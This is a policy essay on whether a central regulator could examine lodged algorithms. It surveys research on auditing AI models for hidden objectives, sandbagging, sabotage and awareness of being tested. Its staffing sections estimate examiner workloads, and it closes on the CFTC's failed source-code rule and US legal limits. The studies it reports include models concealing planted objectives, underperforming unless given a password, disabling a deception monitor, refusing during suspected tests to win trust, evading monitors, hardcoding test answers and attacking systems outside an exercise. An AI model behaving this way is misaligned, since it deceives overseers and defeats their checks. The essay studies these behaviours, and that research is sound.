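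The reward was correct. In every training level, getting the coin and going right required the same moves, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues treat an agent's objective as something to infer from its behaviour, using Bayes' rule:

P(objective | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | objective) × P(objective).

An objective becomes more probable if it predicts the agent's behaviour better than the alternatives do. Observing the agent on a level with the coin in the middle helps to distinguish the two objectives, while watching more of the original levels does not, because both objectives predict the same run there. Suppose an agent whose objective is to get the coin would miss it on the new level 5% of the time, and one whose objective is to reach the right-hand end would miss it 80% of the time. One miss then multiplies the odds in favour of the second objective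 by 16, and two misses multiply them by 256.

An examiner can only do this if she has thought of both explanations. Langosco and colleagues had to consider a third, that the agent was heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and ran more experiments to rule it out. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training reward had given no more weight to colour than to shape.

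A trained model may not have a single objective to find. The CoinRun agents had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future points, and the two parts learned different proxies for the coin.

The problem was easy to reduce once somebody had noticed it. Agents pursued the coin far more often if its position varied in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. An examiner could therefore learn a lot by asking what never varied in a model's training data. For the invented recommender whose survey answers came mostly from fans, she would ask who had answered the survey, then test the ranker on viewers who were tired of the channels they followed.

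### A model with a planted objective

The CoinRun agents were small and had not been trained to hide their objectives. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a large language model an objective, trained it to keep the objective secret, and asked other researchers to find it.

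The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on the documents. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

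Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate the model. Three received its weights and training data. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, as a customer would. All three teams with fuller access found the objective, and the fourth did not.

The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious subjects. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to one recognisable theme. And they tried to make the model itself reveal its secret, for instance by having it write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to keep the secret when it spoke as the assistant, and this training did not fully carry over to the user's role.

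The training data helped so much because it described the quirks outright. The fourth team could see only symptoms, such as an odd ingredient in a recipe, and had to guess what the symptoms had in common. This is good evidence for giving examiners the training data, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck may explain some of the difference.

This result is weaker evidence that examiners could find an objective in a commercial model, because the researchers had planted this one using documents that explained it. An objective that arises by accident, like the CoinRun agents', leaves no such explanation in the files.

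### Automated examiners

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that they had built AI agents to play it instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (which help people make sense of a model's internal activity) found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fix on their first idea, but when the researchers ran many at once and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the model being tested while developing the agents.

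Another of their agents held hundreds of conversations with a model and looked for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of one open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered every user, for example, and another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the copies to conceal it, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

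| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Unfinished texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A way to make the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A way to force the opening words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a separate automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
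| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools worked only on inputs and outputs, and relied on a helper model to write many different prompts for each. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used internal activity improved results on some of the easier models but, on average, worsened them on the models trained more strongly in concealment. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. Agents using them found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But agents that forced the opening words of the model's answers found it in 15 of 16.

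The way the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Average success was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The best tool, which gave the model an unfinished text to continue, reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. A tool can evidently score well because it resembles the method of planting. A regulator would not know which of these groups, if any, a commercial model resembled.

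The agents also overlooked evidence their tools had given them. One model, given impossible programming tasks, cheated by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out components related to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. They used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a more capable one might do better.

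### Accusing innocent models

A regulator would also need to avoid reporting hidden objectives in models that have none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game that measured this risk for a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models that a red team prepared. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviours, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

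The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three innocent ones. They then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further. This time they caught the model they had missed, but their score rose only to two out of five, which they could have matched by accusing every model.

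Further training on a single correct answer from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Even a fairly accurate examination could produce more false positives than true ones if hidden objectives were rare. Suppose that one model in fifty has a hidden objective, and that an examination catches 90% of those models but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 that have a hidden objective and 98 of the 980 that don't.

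Anthropic's auditors did better on an easier test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The test used five models, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign. A co-author who did not know which was which, working with an automated agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours. The sabotage was overt. For example, one model that was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing stopped it from looking for deception at all.

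The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the averages over thousands of test conversations hid it. The human auditor found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts. A regulator with skilled staff could probably catch a model that behaves this badly and this openly, but relying on the automated report alone would be unwise.

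### Models that recognise a test

One of Anthropic's saboteur models also showed how a test can mislead. In a simulated conversation, an employee pressed it to release another model without authorisation. Like many current models, it wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. It wrote that its hidden goal was sabotage and that, if the request was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

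In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that a user needs. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, and covert actions became rarer the more aware it was of being tested. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

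Newer models mention tests more often. Apollo spent three days examining GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At Astra's highest level of effort, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

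OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own employees. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them for Astra and 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it detects only the awareness that a model writes down. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had significant awareness of tests and did not always express it.

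The problem would be especially difficult for a central repository, because a model running on a government machine has no real users and everything it receives is a test. Replaying recorded requests from real users would help, if the regulator could obtain them lawfully. The problem is much smaller for a simple ranker, which is unlikely to learn to recognise an examiner, although a company could program it to do so, as Volkswagen did with its engines.

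### What developers find in their own models

OpenAI relies heavily on reading Astra's chain of thought. This may become less useful because, according to OpenAI's own report, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning and better able to control what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, it evaded monitors designed to detect that behavior. OpenAI admitted that if Astra tried this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it," in a passage quoted by Transformer, an AI newsletter.

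OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol, mainly because of how it behaves. In one test, the company gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a way to cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated the same kind of temptation differently. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

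The two tests give quite different impressions of the same model. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that none of OpenAI's published evidence convincingly shows an improvement over Sol.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported using several interpretability methods on Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words). Its June report on Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. An examiner could not have learned of this awareness from the actions alone.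 But the finding concerns particular actions and does not establish what Mythos 5 pursues in general.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described "no new concerning alignment properties". In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the revision came from what models had done rather than from anything examiners had found in their weights.

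There is also a reason for someone other than the developer to check this work. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, praises Anthropic's report on an earlier model as unusually honest about its limits. But it points out that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A public examiner could use evaluators from a rival developer.

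### How much access an examiner needs

Experiments since 2024 partly support Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. Training data proved valuable in the hidden-objective game, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) exposed the sandbagging model that the British investigators had missed. The case for tools that read internal activity is weaker so far, because they helped in the hidden-objective game but did worse than well-designed prompts in *AuditBench*.

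"Black-box" also covers different kinds of access. In *AuditBench* it includes making a model write the user's messages, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. A law that promised examiners only "black-box access" could leave them with no more access than the unsuccessful fourth team had.

Casper and colleagues have other arguments that do not depend on finding objectives. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish a model from the filters around it. She may credit the model with caution that comes from a filter, which the company could later switch off. A hiring program might also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Access to the data and documents lets an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it, so the company can correct the cause.

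According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, black-box tests have the advantage of working whatever is inside the system, which matters to a regulator that has to compare products from many companies. But they are less reliable for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, so an examiner of such a model has good reason to ask for more access.

Full access would not guarantee success either. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that the maker of some kinds of model can hide a flaw that no practical inspection will reveal.

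### Objectives that nobody planted

Almost all the success rates in these experiments come from models whose flaws researchers had planted. Planting a flaw gives researchers a known answer to check against, but it can make the flaw easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. Planting can also make the flaw harder to find, because the British red team was trying to fool the investigators, whereas a recommender that had drifted towards familiar channels would not have been designed to hide it.

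The dispute would be settled if examiners could reliably find objectives that nobody had planted. This is hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Examiners could write down the objective they think a model pursues and name new situations in which that objective would make it depart from the company's stated purpose, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Other researchers would then put the model in those situations. The examiners would have to predict its behavior correctly more often than people who had only used the live service, and also clear most of the models that were behaving as intended.

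Stored copies of models would allow another test. After a model caused harm that its developer did not expect, researchers could mix the copy deposited before its release with copies of models that had caused no trouble, and ask examiners who did not know which was which to identify it. If they could not, a regulator would have little reason to hold weights to find objectives. The regulator could still measure what algorithms do, as Tutt's standards for cars and hiring programs would require.

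## Whether one body could examine enough algorithms

In the sandbagging game, the British investigators spent up to 240 hours on five models, about six weeks of work for one person, and still misjudged three of them. A central body would have to examine far more than five algorithms.

### How many algorithms there are

The largest counts come from public sites where people share models and code. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known site for trained models, reported more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), which summarizes the company's later figures, gives 2.96 million. GitHub, where programmers store code, had over 5 million AI-related projects by late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

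A regulator could ignore most of these, because many are exercises, abandoned experiments or copies of other models. But the counts leave out algorithms that companies keep private, such as YouTube's ranker and most hiring programs. Nobody seems to know how many of those there are.

The FDA's list of medical devices that use AI is much shorter, because it includes only products the agency has authorised for sale. It had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The FDA compiles the list by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

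MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that companies added 446 public generative AI services to China's register in 2025. They filed another 120 in May and June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These figures are the most useful for estimating a regulator's workload because Chinese officials already test many of the services before launch.

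### How many examiners they would need

The number of examiners a body needs is

examiners = (new algorithms a year × weeks of work on each) / working weeks in a year.

At the rate of May and June, China would add 720 services a year. Suppose examining each one takes six person-weeks, perhaps two people for three weeks, and an examiner works 44 weeks a year. The body would need 720 × 6 / 44, or about 98 examiners. With only 60, it would clear 440 services a year, and its backlog would grow by 280 a year. After five years, 1,400 services would be waiting, almost two years' worth of filings.

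The six weeks are an assumption. Beijing's average filing time of two months includes the time a company spends retraining its model and waiting for a reply, so it doesn't show how long officials worked on each case.

The number of filings also varies a good deal from month to month.

| Period | New services a year at that rate | Examiners needed at 6 weeks each | Examiners needed at 24 weeks each | Yearly growth in backlog with 60 examiners at 6 weeks each |
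|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 61 | 243 | 6 |
| January–February 2026 | 288 | 39 | 157 | None |
| May–June 2026 | 720 | 98 | 393 | 280 |
| September–October 2026 | 798 | 109 | 435 | 358 |

A body that hired 60 people based on the 2025 figures would have looked almost exactly the right size, but by autumn 2026 it would have needed nearly twice as many.

The depth of examination matters even more. If examiners ran their own experiments on the training data and the model's internal activity, each case might take 24 weeks. Sixty examiners would then clear only 110 services a year, and if new services kept arriving at the rate of May and June, the backlog would grow by 610 a year. As a compromise, the body could examine one service in ten for 24 weeks and the others for six, which would take about 128 examiners. These figures exclude repeat examinations after updates and algorithms already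 in use when the body opens.

### Staff, pay and budgets

The EU's AI Office is a useful comparison because it can now demand access to general-purpose models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

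If those 36 people did nothing but examine models, they could complete 264 six-week examinations a year, or 66 of the longer ones. But they also have other work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole.

But the office's share of the algorithms is fairly small, because national authorities supervise most AI systems. One set of the office's first requests for information, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Suppose ten developers each released four important models a year. Examining each of the 40 for 24 weeks would take 22 people, whom an office this size could easily assign.

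Many observers still think the EU has too few staff to enforce its AI Act. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports one researcher's estimate that about 35 staff work on the most powerful models, and says the job will probably need more than 150. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times found that limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement.

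Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the office's two enforcement units had 71 people and that it expected to fill about 40 more posts in 2027. But the terms in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) would put off many of the people it needs. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two of the EU's official languages and pass a selection test. The posts depend on the 2027 budget. An experienced model tester in London or San Francisco might not be eligible, and one who is would have to leave just as she had become most useful. Dagens PS also blames the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot compete with salaries at AI companies.

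Other public bodies are roughly the same size or smaller. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which gives the Commission technical help with recommenders under the Digital Services Act, opened in Seville in 2023 with about 30 staff. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and offered some of them up to about £145,000 a year, far more than most British civil servants earn. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with about $10 million in 2024. The British and American bodies have relied mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation, so they have been able to choose their cases. A body that received every algorithm by law could choose which ones to examine only if the law allowed it.

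A large country or the EU could easily pay the salaries of a central body's examiners. If each examiner cost €150,000 a year, 98 would cost about €15 million and 393 about €59 million, before the cost of computers. It would be much harder to find several hundred people who can investigate a large model and are willing to do it for a public salary.

### Choosing what to examine

Any central body would therefore have to leave most algorithms unexamined. The obvious way to choose which to examine is by the computing power used to train them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the view of Chloé Touzet, who leads policy work at the campaign group SaferAI, that regulators should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. A threshold of computing power picks out roughly those companies. Developers can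 estimate the computing power before training starts, and models trained with more of it generally have more abilities. The threshold suits general-purpose models well because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

The harm an algorithm does often depends little on its size. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It adds up points for nine facts, such as the defendant's age and any past failures to appear in court, and a clerk could do the sum on paper.

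Australia's "Robodebt" program was hardly more complicated. It took a benefit claimant's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and counted the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she claimed benefits. Her yearly income would be A$26,000, so the program would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was out of work and calculate that she owed money back. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method.

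No threshold of computing power would catch either program, although both are much easier to examine than a large model. An examiner could read the rules in a day and perhaps spend the rest of the week testing them on realistic cases. At a week each, 11 people could examine 500 such programs a year. A threshold would also miss most of the models downloaded from Hugging Face. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads there, baeke.info reports.

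Selecting algorithms by their number of users would cover the large recommenders, as the Digital Services Act does, but would miss the bail program, whose only users are court staff. Counting the people an algorithm makes decisions about would be better, but could still miss a program that decides who gets an organ transplant, which may affect only a few thousand people a year. These numbers are also hard to know before launch, when an examination could prevent the most harm.

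The FDA, which selects by area of use, has shown that one agency can examine hundreds of products. It authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. However, about 96% of the devices on its list at the time had come through a shorter route, 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new algorithm regulator would have no approved products for comparison, so its first examinations would probably take longest.

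Sorting algorithms by area of use also works poorly for general-purpose models. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. But patients can ask an ordinary chatbot about their symptoms, even if its developer never sold it as a medical device.

### One examination for many models

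Many models are modified versions of a few others, so a regulator could save much work by examining each original once. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. People added 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of 2026. Examining each new one for six weeks would take about 9,000 to 10,500 people.

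China already reduces the work this way. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that in September and October 2026 local offices registered 224 apps and functions that use a model already on file, in addition to the 133 full filings. If a central body had to examine all 357 for six weeks each, it would need about 292 examiners, compared with 109 for the full filings alone.

An examination of an original model can miss changes that a later developer makes. All 56 models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench* came from the same Llama model, and someone who had examined only that model could not have found the planted bias towards Russia. A regulator could require a new examination when a developer trains a model further for a sensitive use, such as screening tenants, and exempt most other modified models.

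### Sampling and automated examination

Random sampling would limit the work without letting companies know which algorithms are safe from scrutiny. If the body examined 5% of China's 720 services for 24 weeks each, it would need 20 people. Choosing at random would also reduce suspicion that officials pick targets for political reasons.

A sample is a good way to estimate how common a fault is but a poor way to find rare faults. If one service in fifty had a hidden objective, the 720 would include about 14 of them, and a 5% sample would on average contain fewer than one. Sampling therefore relies mainly on deterrence. If a company saved €1 million by skipping its own safety tests and had a 5% chance of being examined, it would profit on average unless the fine exceeded €20 million, or €40 million if examiners caught only half the faults. Even a huge fine cannot deter a company from a fault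 it doesn't know about, though it might persuade the company to look harder.

Software could instead examine every algorithm and pass the suspicious ones to people. An automated examiner that flagged 90% of the services with hidden objectives and 10% of the rest would flag about 84 of the 720, and 11 people could then spend six weeks on each. This would reduce the work more than any other option, but nobody has shown that software can achieve those error rates on commercial models, and even the best tools in *AuditBench* often missed the planted behaviour. A developer could also run the same software in private and adjust its model until the warnings stopped.

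A regulator could combine several of these methods. It might spend 24 weeks on each of 40 general-purpose models, 25 recommenders from the largest platforms and 36 other services chosen at random, and a week on each of 500 small programs that decide matters such as bail and benefits. That would take about 66 examiners, slightly fewer than the AI Office has in its two enforcement units. One body could plausibly manage this, though it would never examine most of the algorithms that companies lodged with it.

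### Times and costs that regulators could publish

These estimates all depend on guesses about how long an examination takes. If each took twice as long, the combined plan would need about 133 examiners. Public bodies could fairly easily replace the guesses with data by publishing the staff hours, computing costs, type of algorithm and level of access for each examination, without naming the company or revealing secrets. They should also report whether later events confirmed the findings, because a quick examination is of little use if it misses the fault.

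The FDA already publishes target times and fees for reviewing medical devices. In the year to September 2025, it charged a standard fee of about $24,000 for a 510(k) submission and about $541,000 for a full application for the riskiest devices. Fees only roughly reflect the cost of the work, but a more than twentyfold difference suggests that an average for all algorithms would be of little use and that regulators should publish figures for each type.

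At 720 a year, 60 examiners could keep up with the services in China's count only if the average examination took less than about 3.7 weeks. If published records showed that examiners could reliably find serious faults in that time, a central body of ordinary size could examine every new service. If it usually took them several months, the body would have to choose its cases, much as regulators with inspection powers already do.

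## Whether lodged algorithms could be kept secret and secure

A central repository would have to guard every algorithm it held, including the many that its staff never had time to examine. American trading firms feared for the safety of their code under a much milder plan, which would have let them store the code themselves, and the plan failed.

### Regulation Automated Trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at an agreed price on a later date. According to its 2015 proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading*, automated systems were on at least one side of over 60% of futures trading in roughly the two years to October 2014. The proposal would have made firms test their trading programs, monitor them while they ran, and keep a "source code repository" containing all the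 code used in live trading and a record of who made each material change, when, and why.

The CFTC wanted to reduce the risk that a faulty program would disrupt a market. It gave the example of Knight Capital, a share-trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. The firm had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, and the old code sent out millions of unwanted orders. The CFTC cited the failure in support of its rules on testing and supervision as a whole, but a log of changes would help anyone investigating a similar failure.

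The firms would have kept the repositories themselves. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explained that they would have had to open them on request to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department. Before the proposal, the CFTC could get code in fewer situations, and firms could often negotiate the conditions.

The commissioners approved the proposal unanimously, Finextra reported, but most of the industry was appalled. Markets Media's *The CFTC (Still) Wants Your Intellectual Property*, written by lawyers at Crow & Cushing, gives the main reason, which is that a firm's code, unlike its records of past trades, shows what it intends to buy and sell next. A rival with the code could buy first and sell to the firm at a higher price. Some firms do not let all of their own employees see the code.

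Other critics doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code, or said that no one could explain a strange trade from the code alone, without the log files showing what the program had been reacting to. One wondered whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's source code if a trader had built an algorithm in a spreadsheet.

Defenders of the proposal included Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It argued that investigators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Some critics accepted part of the plan. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supported a duty to preserve code and track changes to it, but objected to the word "repository" and to the terms on which officials could inspect the code.

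### The special call

In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a revised rule in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). It argued that critics had misread the first version, and that it had never meant to move all the code into a central store. The revised rule would have required about 120 firms to keep their code, records of changes and log files for five years. The definition of code included settings and parameters, so a firm would also have had to keep its equivalent of Twitter's multipliers.

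Officials would need a subpoena to get the code for a formal investigation. For ordinary oversight, such as finding out why a market had suddenly fallen, they could use a "special call", a direct order to the firm. Either would require a vote of the commissioners. The staff might then read the code at the firm's offices, receive it on a computer with no network connection, or have the firm transfer it to a secure CFTC system.

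The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT* reported that the chairman, Timothy Massad, thought the special call merely gave the CFTC the same tools it already had for other traders.

*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, which gives the owner a chance to challenge what officials want, when they want it and how they will take it. A special call would remove that chance, and it would save no time because it also required a vote. The oversight staff could also pass the code to enforcement staff, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

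Giancarlo also complained that the CFTC had listed safe ways to read the code but had not committed to using any of them. He suggested a rule requiring staff to read code only on the owner's premises or on computers not connected to the internet, and to return it afterwards.

The CFTC might have found it hard to return the code. The futures industry's trade association, FIA (2017), argued that any code the CFTC held would probably count as a federal record, which officials can destroy only under the National Archives' rules or a court order. Any law setting up a repository would therefore need its own rule on deletion.

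Giancarlo became acting chairman in early 2017. Later that year a new commissioner, Brian Quintenz, declared the source code plan "D-E-A-D". The commissioners withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). One of the two dissenters, Dan Berkovitz, said it had some value. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) also ruled out future proposals that would make firms hand over their code without a subpoena. The commissioners instead proposed three general principles that would bind only the exchanges, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*.

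The CFTC's rule never took effect, so it offers little evidence about whether a regulator can keep code safe. But its failure is strong evidence that a repository would be hard to pass, because the source code provision only required about 120 firms to keep their own code and let officials see it after a vote. That provision was not the only cause of the failure. Firms also disliked the registration requirements and the detailed rules on risk controls, and by 2020 the commission had different members.

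Much of the industry would have accepted a compromise in which owners had to preserve their code but could go to court before handing it over. Markets Media's lawyers proposed this, though they found some of the opposition "a bit overwrought".

### What American law lets a regulator demand

Giancarlo's argument about due process has some support in the courts. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. The Court allows exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing. An algorithm regulator could avoid the problem fairly easily by giving owners a few days to challenge a demand before a judge.

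In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government must pay for a secret that it takes. Before Monsanto could sell its pesticides, it had to submit health, safety and environmental research that had cost it more than $23.6 million. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish some of this research and use it when assessing rivals' products.

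The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation. Publishing a secret can destroy that property, because its value lies in competitors not having it. Whether the EPA had to pay depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each document.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use by the EPA be a taking? |
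|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with the permitted uses set out | No |

A company that knew the conditions and still submitted its data to sell pesticides could hardly complain that the government had taken its property. The conditions only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for the middle period, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the EPA from using the law.

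An algorithm regulator could probably rely on *Monsanto* to require code or weights as a condition of release, much as Nevada does for slot machines. It should settle the rules on disclosure before it accepts any code or weights, because a later government that broke a promise of secrecy might have to pay for the damage, which could be billions of dollars for a leading model's weights.

The case has limits, however. The Court stressed that pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation, which is less true of video feeds. In a 2015 dispute about raisins, the Court refused to treat permission to sell ordinary produce as a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for property. Lawyers for a software company would surely argue that releasing an app is more like selling raisins than selling pesticides.

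### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements may also limit a country's ability to make foreign companies lodge their code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) restricts governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software. According to Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, a regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation or proceeding if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

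In each country, the article protects only owners from the other two. The United States could therefore require Google, which owns YouTube, to lodge its code in Washington, but Canada could not generally require Google to lodge it in Ottawa before Canadians could use YouTube. Canada could still demand the code while investigating a particular complaint. The agreement thus leaves more room for inspection on demand than for a general repository.

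Public Citizen thinks the exception is too narrow, because officials may need to see an algorithm before they can find grounds to investigate it. The objection is fair when the harm is hard to see from outside, as with a hiring program that marks down older applicants. It is weaker for a recommender that regulators can test by opening accounts.

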